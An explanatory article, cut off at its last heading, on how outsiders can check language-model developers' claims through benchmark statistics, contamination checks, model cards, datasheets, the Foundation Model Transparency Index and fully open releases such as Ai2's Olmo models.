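# Trustworthy development and evaluation of language models: the records, checks and audits that outsiders can rely on

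## What an outsider must take on trust

Natural language processing (NLP), which dates from the 1950s, is the branch of computer science that builds software to analyse, translate and produce human language. According to *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), most NLP systems followed explicit logical rules until the 1980s. Today's systems learn from examples instead. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. If trained on enough text, it can also summarise, translate, write code and answer questions.

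Developers, meaning the companies, laboratories and research groups that train language models, publish claims about what text they used for training, which tests they ran and how well the model did. Customers choose products based on these claims. Most customers, researchers, regulators and journalists are outsiders, meaning they do not work for the developer and cannot see its internal work.

### From raw text to finished product

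Developers start building a model by collecting an enormous amount of text from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form that a model can learn from. During the next stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

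Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They test the model between rounds of training and repeat the process until the results satisfy them. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluation is therefore part of development, and a developer's engineers may have been tracking a benchmark score for months before it is published.

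Customers get a system built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers go on adjusting both the models and the software after release. Outsiders see little of this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the way leading developers build, test and safeguard their systems is largely opaque to the users, insurers, investors and policymakers who depend on them.

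### A score of 86.0%

Take an invented but ordinary case. A developer announces that its new model scores 86.0% on a benchmark of 500 questions, against 83.4% for a rival's model. In whole questions, that is 430 right answers against 417. Most readers will conclude that the new model is better at whatever the benchmark is about, and that they would notice the difference if they bought it. For that to follow, at least six things have to be true:

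1. The questions and their answers were not in the training data. A model that met them there (the field calls this contamination) may simply be reciting.
2. The benchmark measures the ability it is named after, a quality that researchers call construct validity. If a model can guess the answers to a "reasoning" test from the wording of the options, the test measures something else.
3. The settings were comparable: the same instructions for both models, the same tools, the same allowance of computing time and tries.
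4. The published score was not the best of many attempts.
5. The gap is bigger than chance alone would readily produce.
6. The model that took the test is the model on sale.

A reader who has only the announcement can begin to check just one of these, the role of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n the number of questions. That comes to about 1.6 percentage points for the new model and 1.7 for its rival. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.3 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, from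 roughly −1.9 to +7.1 points. Zero is well inside that range, so luck in the choice of questions could account for the whole lead. The benchmark would need nearly 1,500 questions for the interval around a 2.6-point lead to exclude zero.

This calculation is crude and a little unfair to the developer. If both models answered the same questions, and tend to find the same ones hard, much of the luck cancels out. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and working from those differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that this pairing makes the same gap more statistically significant. In the invented case, the lead would pass the usual test if there were at most 43 questions that only one model got right, such as 28 that only the new model answered correctly and 15 that only the rival did. With more such questions,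 it would fail. But the announcement gives only two averages, and nobody can do the subtraction without the results for each question.

Other complications mostly count against the developer. Benchmarks often ask several questions about the same passage of text, and those questions are not independent draws. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. The paper behind the software library *evalci* (2026) points out that, with the usual randomness in a model's answers, its scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Readers also cannot simply rely on the error bars that developers print. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

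This kind of randomness also makes it possible to raise a reported score by making repeated attempts and reporting the best one. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will, on average, beat the model's average by about a point and a half, which is more than half of the advertised lead.

Even a clean score is limited evidence of how a system will perform in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier than test questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may also become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

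### Trust and trustworthiness

The developer may be telling the truth, but anyone who believes the announcement is taking a good deal on trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) separates trust, an attitude people hold, from trustworthiness, a property of the thing they rely on. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a particular thing it is supposed to do, if it is capable of doing that thing. People trust the model if they believe it will do it and accept the risk that it won't. Either can exist without the other, as when people rely on bad models or ignore good ones.

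On this account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether people's trust would change if the model became better or worse. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of users who trust a model because its interface looks professional. These users would go on trusting it if somebody made its predictions worse without telling them, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent.

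They have in mind a person using an AI model, but their strict test also applies to a developer's announcement. Suppose the 500 questions had leaked into the training data, or the 86.0% was the best of thirty runs. If the announcement would have read the same, the belief it produces is unwarranted in this sense, however honest the developer may be. A reader needs evidence that would have been different if the claim were false.

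Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of such evidence. People can follow a model's reasoning and find that it matches what good reasoning should look like, or they can judge the model by its behaviour, as patients judge a doctor by a record of correct diagnoses. Outsiders mostly have to judge language models by their behaviour. This leads to what the paper calls extrinsic trust, which is "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme", so outsiders have to decide whether to trust the test and whoever ran it.

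An outsider cannot retrace every step behind a benchmark score, let alone behind a model, but can still have good grounds for believing the score. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, people have good grounds for a belief if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) applied this idea to computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to machine learning. Durán argues that the signs of a reliable process lie largely outside the algorithm, in sound methods, competent people and a research community able to reject bad results. He draws a comparison with observations made through a microscope. Colleagues who did not make an observation themselves still have some reason to believe it, because the microscope's makers used the laws of optics to build and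 calibrate it, its users know what they are looking for, and trained colleagues can accept or dispute what the users report.

But "reliable" here means right most of the time. If 95% of the claims from a testing procedure are true, about five in every hundred that someone reads will be false, and nothing distinguishes them from the true ones.

A high score doesn't show that a process is reliable either. Durán's example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy dropped to 48%, as it should if the original result was more than an artefact of the method. This was good work by most technical standards, but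 Durán objects that nobody is entitled to believe that someone is a criminal on the basis of facial features, and that no accuracy figure can change that. A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing precisely and repeatably.

### Verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders were poorly placed to tell whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote after a workshop in April 2019, addresses this problem. It observes that airline passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind aviation safety, not on the manufacturer's publicity. Brundage and his co-authors wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and argument. A promise to follow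 a published protocol for handling data meets this definition, while a promise to act in society's interests barely does.

The report sorts the means of supporting such claims into three groups. Institutional mechanisms influence people and their incentives: audits by independent bodies, red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), bounties for outsiders who discover bias or safety problems, and shared incident reports. Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system, through records of how its developers built and used it, methods for interpreting what it does, and training techniques that protect private data. The hardware group includes secure chips, exact accounting of computing power, and public funding to give academics enough computing power to test industry's claims. One hardware technique, remote attestation, could help customers check whether the model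 sold is the model that was tested. The machine cryptographically signs a statement of which software it is running, which a customer could use to check that a cloud service has not substituted a weaker model for the one it advertised.

Much of the later work takes up individual items from this list; *Frontier AI Auditing*, with the same lead author, is a book-length treatment of the first. But the 2020 report acknowledges limits to verifiability. Claims that nobody asks to see verified will probably stay unverified. When someone does find a claim false, the people it harms may lack the power to make the developer change anything, and the report looks to regulation for that. The claims that matter most also tend to be harder to verify. A developer can feasibly show that a model got 430 of the 500 questions on a test right, but it is far harder to show that the model reasons better than its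 rival, which is what the customer wanted to know. This last problem is probably the hardest to solve, because a developer can publish a narrow claim that is true and leave readers to infer the broad one.

### Evaluations and audits

Checking is first-party when the developer does it and third-party when an independent organisation does. Third-party work is common on at least some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that reported evaluations after a model's release and classed 211 as entirely third-party and 17 as entirely first-party; in the other 20, a developer reported on its own model alongside other people's. But according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. The developer can see everything but has a stake in the answer, while independent evaluators,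 who have no such stake, often cannot see enough to judge.

The kind of check also matters. An evaluation measures what a model does, using a benchmark or any other test. An audit examines a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the auditor has obtained. Mökander and colleagues add that an audit should be systematic and independent, and that the auditor should report the result to the people it concerns.

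An outside laboratory that reruns the 500 questions on the new model is carrying out a third-party evaluation, which produces a score, perhaps 85.2%. An auditor would judge whether the claim in the announcement holds. The auditor would want the training data, to search it for the questions; the run logs, which are the saved records of each evaluation, to count the attempts; the settings for both models; and some proof that the weights tested are the ones customers now use. The auditor might well rerun the benchmark too.

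Readers can expect too much of that judgement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower task that auditors have taken on. An auditor could confirm every figure in the announcement against the logs, but if the criteria did not cover construct validity, readers still would not know whether the benchmark tests the ability it is named for.

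## Datasheets, model cards and transparency scores

Before an auditor can test a developer's claims, the developer has to write them down. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups, most of them in the United States, proposed standard forms for this. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, trace each form to a precedent outside AI, such as datasheets for electronic parts, nutrition labels on food, or descriptions of participants in medical studies. Because a form has a fixed list of fields, the writer has to think about each one, and readers can see which ones the writer skipped.

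### What the documents contain

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Batya Friedman, an information scientist, proposed data statements in 2018 for the datasets that NLP researchers use to train and test their systems. They were worried about bias, because a language dataset records how certain people speak or write, and a system trained on it may work badly for everyone else. A bank in Lagos that buys a complaints system trained on English data would want to know whether that data came from young Americans on Twitter.

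The original form had nine elements and the current one has 15. After a header and a summary, the writer explains why the dataset includes these texts and not others (the curation rationale), describes any older datasets they came from, and names the language varieties as exactly as possible. One element describes the speakers, and another describes the annotators who labelled what they said. Others cover the situation in which people spoke or wrote, the processing of the text afterwards, and "capture quality", meaning faults in recording, scanning or downloading. The rest are limitations, metadata, disclosures and ethical review, a glossary, and a space for anything else.

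Datasheets for datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, apply to data of any kind. People who train a model on somebody else's dataset often don't know how it came about, and the model can fail when they use it in a setting unlike the one the data came from. According to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, a datasheet has 56 questions in seven sections. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* summarises them as follows:

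- creation: who made the dataset;
- composition: what it contains, including labels, gaps and sensitive information;
- collection: how its makers chose the samples, and whether people consented;
- pre-processing: how they cleaned and labelled it;
- uses: what else people have done with it;
- distribution: who may have it, and under what licence;
- maintenance: who corrects and updates it.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in 2019, drawing inspiration from TRIPOD, a medical checklist for reporting on models that predict disease. They meant the card to accompany a datasheet. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* lists the card's nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The factors, which are central to the proposal, are the groups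 or conditions across which performance might vary. A model that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time for four-fifths of its users and 70% for the rest. The average conceals this difference, so the card should give the results for each group.

AI companies now also publish system cards with their main releases, which cover the whole product, including filters, tools and interface as well as the model. The wider scope is useful because a component's behaviour can change once engineers build it into a larger system, as Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. System cards typically report tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts by red teams to get round the safeguards, and what the company did about the results. But there is no agreed list of fields, so each company decides what its card covers and can change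 this from one card to the next. This makes a missing topic much harder to spot than an empty box on a form.

### Two cards for the same model

The invented developer whose model scored 86.0% on a 500-question benchmark might publish a model card that includes these four fields. Each appears with an evasive version.

| Field | Filled in | Evasive |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web text, code and licensed books, all from before March 2026. An appendix names the five largest sources. | A diverse mixture of publicly available and licensed data. |
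| Evaluation data | 500 questions. We searched the training text for every run of 13 words in each question and found matches for 31 questions. | We took steps to limit overlap with common benchmarks. |
| Quantitative analyses | 430 of 500 correct in one run (86.0%, standard error 1.6 points); 400 of 469 without the matched questions (85.3%). We had tried 12 earlier checkpoints on the same questions. The rival's 83.4% is from its own announcement, and we do not know its settings. | 86.0%, ahead of the leading rival at 83.4%. |
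| Caveats | On the 45 longest questions the model got only 32 right (71%). | The model may sometimes produce inaccurate output. |

The statements in the evasive column could all be true, but they would be equally true if the search had found 310 matches or the developer had tried 200 checkpoints. By the standard that Brundage and colleagues set for verifiable claims, they are hardly claims, because almost nothing could show them to be false.

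Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the safety sections of model cards often rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests, the failures testers observed, or the conditions under which the safeguards fail.

The filled-in version is much more useful because it helps a reader assess contamination, repeated attempts, chance and the comparison with the rival. It doesn't show that the benchmark measures reasoning, or that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. The reader also still has to trust the developer's count of 31 matches.

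### Which fields developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of what developers write in model cards, but its data are from October 2022. It covered the 74,970 models then on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models. About 43% of them (32,111) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords that identify the standard sections. The table gives the share of cards with each section filled in.

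| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had trained the model but not how well it worked. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, so roughly 4% of all cards did. These results were mostly averages over a whole test set, a practice Mitchell and her colleagues had wanted to move away from.

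Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched the standard text of two model-building tools, which had evidently written them. Automation may be the easiest way to get a field filled, but McMillan-Major and colleagues oppose automating data statements because they think a useful one requires its writer to engage with the data. Which approach is right seems to depend on the field. Software can log the electricity that a training run consumed, but a person has to explain why one set of texts was chosen over another.

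Liang and colleagues tested whether detailed model cards increase downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models. For the 16 models whose cards went up in the week of 14 November 2022, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5%). For the 26 models that got theirs a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, no more than in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the earlier group. This explanation isn't very convincing, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after 14 November and the comparison models went through it too. The experiment doesn't settle whether cards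 attract users, and it did not test whether users understood the models any better.

More recent studies find fewer missing cards, at least for widely used models. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models with public weights in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had some safety-specific content, though it was often buried in a general description. Only 106 mentioned an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

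Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related keywords in each card and compared the counts with downloads. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a finding that the 1,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face have better documentation than the bottom 1,000. Both results can be true, because downloads may separate serious releases from abandoned experiments without showing which serious developers write better cards. A keyword count is also a poor measure of quality, because a card full of empty warnings would score well.

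*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards category by category. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% listed uses for which the model was unsuitable, and about 20% included anything on interpretability, meaning how people might understand the model's workings. The share covering evaluation is far above the 15.4% for 2022, but this is weak evidence that developers have improved because the sample is small and the method differs.

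Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or reward it for answers that another model prefers. Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely disclose this in any standard way. This newer kind of omission bears directly on test scores. In the invented case, the other model might have learned the benchmark's questions and passed them on in different words, and the developer's search for matching runs of 13 words would miss them.

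### Documenting datasets

In May 2020 McMillan-Major and colleagues held an online workshop at which 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked on data statements, which document datasets, for 29 datasets. They met for two hours on each of three days and finished the drafts as homework. Participants interviewed one another about the datasets, which worked well because an outsider's questions drew out a useful level of detail. The drafts also revealed flaws in the form. People put general introductions in the curation rationale because it came first, so the new version has a header and summary before it.

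Participants advised starting to write while still building the dataset, since some of the information is hard to recover later. Winecoff and Bogen make the same point about AI development in general. Their review of 37 proposed forms and 22 studies of documentation in use suggests that so many fields stay empty because organisations give staff too little time and reward for the work, the people who know the answers work in different teams, and the forms don't fit into anyone's daily routine.

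The workshop's participants were volunteers, so it is better evidence that people can write data statements than that they will. Datasheets have spread further than data statements. The paper proposing them had more than 1,000 citations when McMillan-Major and colleagues wrote. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recommended datasheets, data statements or nutrition labels for the datasets that researchers published in its datasets track in 2021 and 2022.

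Such documentation can be inaccurate. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources, creators and licences. On popular hosting sites, they found the licence missing for more than 70% of datasets, and error rates above 50%. A developer who trusted those pages could easily break a licence without knowing it. Most of these mistakes probably came from carelessness as datasets passed from one site to the next. The audit shows that unchecked documentation can be badly wrong even when its writers have little reason to mislead anyone.

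### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies that develop foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Most of the models in the index are language models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the index since 2023, and the December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about its main model, with one point for each yes. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 concern what happens after release, from usage policies to the number of users.

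A company earns a point by publishing information specific enough to meet a written standard. For example, it must name the five largest sources of its licensed data, and it must release the code and prompts for its evaluations to count as reproducible. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as general as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. A company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can generally still get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

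Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies each for a report addressing every indicator, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six more that they considered too important to leave out, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the others by discussion. The companies could then respond to their draft scores, which raised the average by almost ten points.

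The index therefore measures whether companies disclose information, so a company can score a point for disclosing a bad practice. It could also score one for a false statement that was detailed enough, because the scorers have no access to the training run.

### The results for 2025

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). All three sell mainly to businesses. The other companies were Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14).

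Training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. On the basic properties of the data, such as its size and the languages in it, companies averaged 15% of the available points, and eight of the 13 got none. On computing they averaged 26%, and the only item that more than half of them disclosed was whose computers they had used. Companies that let anyone download their model's weights scored higher on average, but three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, finished in the lower half. A company can also release a model's weights without fully disclosing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

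The findings on evaluation matter most for the invented announcement. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability scores for their models, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the 17-point drop as a decline in transparency. It is unclear how much of the drop is real, because the researchers rewrote the index between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are altered versions of old ones, and nine are unchanged. The researchers also deliberately made several of the standards stricter.

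The list of companies changed as well. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22 points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49. Most of the drop in the overall average therefore comes from scoring different companies, and the stricter indicators may explain some of the rest.

Even that smaller figure combines rises and falls. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because its main model had public weights in 2024 but not in 2025, and partly because it stopped writing its own report. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote, partly because a company can disclose information in its report that nobody could have found elsewhere.

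A better way to compare the years is to look at particular facts that companies stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed the equivalent. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated classifiers caught misuse, and how the company then warned, suspended or banned users. Its card for the later o3 model had far less on the subject. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of those contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. This evidence supports the claim of a decline, at least at some of the best-known companies, but it doesn't show how large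 the decline is in points.

### The charge of "transparency theater"

Critics' more basic complaint, which they sometimes call "transparency theater", is that the company that writes the card wants to sell the model, and nobody compares the card with the training run. Liang and colleagues note that model cards have no equivalent of the peer review that scientific papers go through. Readers may then trust a long card because it looks professional, which is the kind of unwarranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues described.

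What companies disclose fits this suspicion. Twelve companies in the 2025 index published capability results, which help to sell a model, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Model cards on Hugging Face also contain disclaimers, many of them sensible, that protect the developer at least as much as the reader. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production", compared with 11.6% of limitations sections overall.

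Defenders of documentation reply that people can hold a company to a written statement. This has happened on a small scale. Google had publicly committed to releasing documentation for its models, and British lawmakers took the matter up when the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 came out late. But the statement has to be precise. If the invented developer writes that it found 31 matching questions, a former employee, a court or an auditor with access to the data could show if that was a lie. "We took steps" would be much harder to disprove. Somebody also needs the access and the motive to check, which a model card doesn't provide.

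They also argue that standard forms expose omissions, and the evidence for this is better. Without a list of indicators, hardly anyone would know that none of the 13 companies discloses the overlap between its training data and tests. The index also forces companies to refuse disclosure openly. Anthropic's entries for 27 indicators state that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

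Public scoring sometimes leads companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each while taking part in the index. In 2025, some disclosed for the first time how they protect their model weights from theft, and eight of the 13 now do so. Poor marks seem to prompt disclosure where it is easy, but companies have remained opaque about training data in all three editions.

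Documentation may also help inside the company. Winecoff and Bogen write that it could make staff think about ethical questions and encourage good practice. For example, an engineer who has to report the number of matching questions must first look for them. But outsiders can't see whether documentation had these effects, so the possibility gives them little reason to believe the card.

On balance, the critics are right that a card by itself proves very little. Their complaint is much stronger against vague cards than against precise ones, and it is an argument for checking the cards. Auditors need a company's written claims in order to have something to check.

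### Reasons for withholding information

Some gaps have reasonable explanations, and Google gave the index more specific ones than most companies did. It said that outsiders who knew its training data sources could plant harmful text in them, a practice known as data poisoning. It also said that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, might let competitors or attackers work out how Google built it, and that the industry has no standard method for measuring environmental impact.

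Outsiders cannot easily judge the argument about trade secrets. IBM and Writer published the computing power behind their models without obvious harm, which suggests that other companies could too. But IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer at $7 to 8 million, whereas a leading system costs hundreds of millions, so its developer has more to lose by helping rivals. The argument about security is easier to test. Wan and colleagues point out that Google and Anthropic, which cite security when they withhold other things, both disclosed enough about their protections against theft to earn the point.

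Privacy can also be a good reason to leave a field blank. Participants in the data statements workshop came from countries with different views of which personal details are sensitive. In a dataset of recordings from one small village, a table of the speakers' ages and occupations might be enough to identify them.

Lawsuits give developers another reason to withhold information about their training data. Copyright holders are suing several developers over this data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Lawyers would probably advise developers facing such claims to publish as little as possible about their sources. But this secrecy protects developers from people who may have valid claims against them, so outsiders seem to have little reason to accept legal risk as a justification.

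None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of test questions that turned up in the training data. Publishing that number would reveal almost nothing about how a company built its model, would identify nobody, and would not help an attacker, though it might make the model's score look worse. A company that cannot show its training data to the public could still show it to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality. According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only one of the 13 companies in the index that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

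## Releasing the data, code and checkpoints

A developer can also publish its data, code and checkpoints so that anyone can check its claims. If the invented developer published its training text, anyone could search it for all 500 questions, without having to trust the developer's count of 31 matches or send in an auditor to confirm it. A few developers publish everything, but many more release only the finished weights and call the model open.

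### Open weights and fully open models

With open weights, anyone can download the finished model and run it on their own computers. This removes some doubts about a score, because outsiders can rerun the 500 questions as often as they like, give two models the same settings, and keep a copy that the developer cannot alter. But nobody can tell from the weights what text the developer used for training or how many checkpoints it tried before choosing this one.

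A fully open model comes with its training data, training code, intermediate checkpoints, logs and evaluation code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls this whole sequence the "model flow".

Definitions of openness differ mainly over the data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires a developer to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. The developer does not have to release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The description must explain where the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale.

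The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues proposed the same year, has three classes. Class III requires the final weights, the architecture and basic documentation such as a model card. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and Class I adds the training datasets themselves. A model can therefore meet the OSI's definition but reach only Class II.

The OSI argued mainly that developers can often lawfully train on material they may not republish, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would exclude models trained on it. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that training data does for a model what source code does for a program, so people who lack it cannot properly study or change the model. The critics have the better case when the aim is to check a developer's claims. A good description of the data might help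 somebody build a similar model, but if that model scored 85% on the benchmark, the score would not show whether the original had been trained on the questions. A list of public web addresses is more useful, although pages change and disappear.

### What Ai2 publishes

Olmo, probably the best-known family of fully open language models, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle. Ai2 released Olmo 3, its flagship, in November 2025 and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, that December. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights).

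Ai2 published the 5.9 trillion tokens it prepared for pre-training and the pool of about 9 trillion it drew them from, so outsiders can see what it left out. It also released the data for the later stages, checkpoints from each stage, training logs, its evaluation suite, and the programs it used to remove duplicates and test questions.

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models for researchers with modest computers. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

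### Searching the training text

Reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so search programs sort the text in advance. They list every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. All copies of a phrase are then next to one another in the list, and the programs find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

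Such an index can be several times as large as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed kind, popular in genetics, that takes up 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for material from 24 popular benchmarks. They cut each benchmark item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces turned up. Twelve benchmarks had more than trivial overlap, and the reading test SQuAD had as much as 40%. SQuAD's figure is less serious than it sounds, because for reading tests they searched for the passages, which SQuAD takes from Wikipedia, and not the questions.

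Xu and colleagues searched text that many developers probably use. With Olmo, outsiders can search the text that Ai2 says it used and work out the overlap themselves. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed such overlap.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

A tool called OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and looks for the same words in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

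1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
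4. Merge overlapping stretches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

In the first step, the program takes each starting position in the answer and searches for all the text from there to the end, because looking up every possible stretch would be very slow. The full text almost never exists in the training data, so the search ends between two neighbours in the sorted list, and the longest match must be with one of them. In a test on 98 conversations, OLMoTrace took about 4.5 seconds per answer to search the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an OLMo 2 model.

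In one example, the model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a line of its calculation word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled that step instead of working it out, which matters to anyone using the problem as a test.

An OLMoTrace match does not establish that the model learned anything from the document, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model might have produced the same words without training on that page. The claim in Ai2's launch announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why" is therefore too strong. OLMoTrace also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool often fails to rank the true source of a piece of code first after the variables are renamed, because only short fragments still match and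 many documents share them.

### Comparing checkpoints

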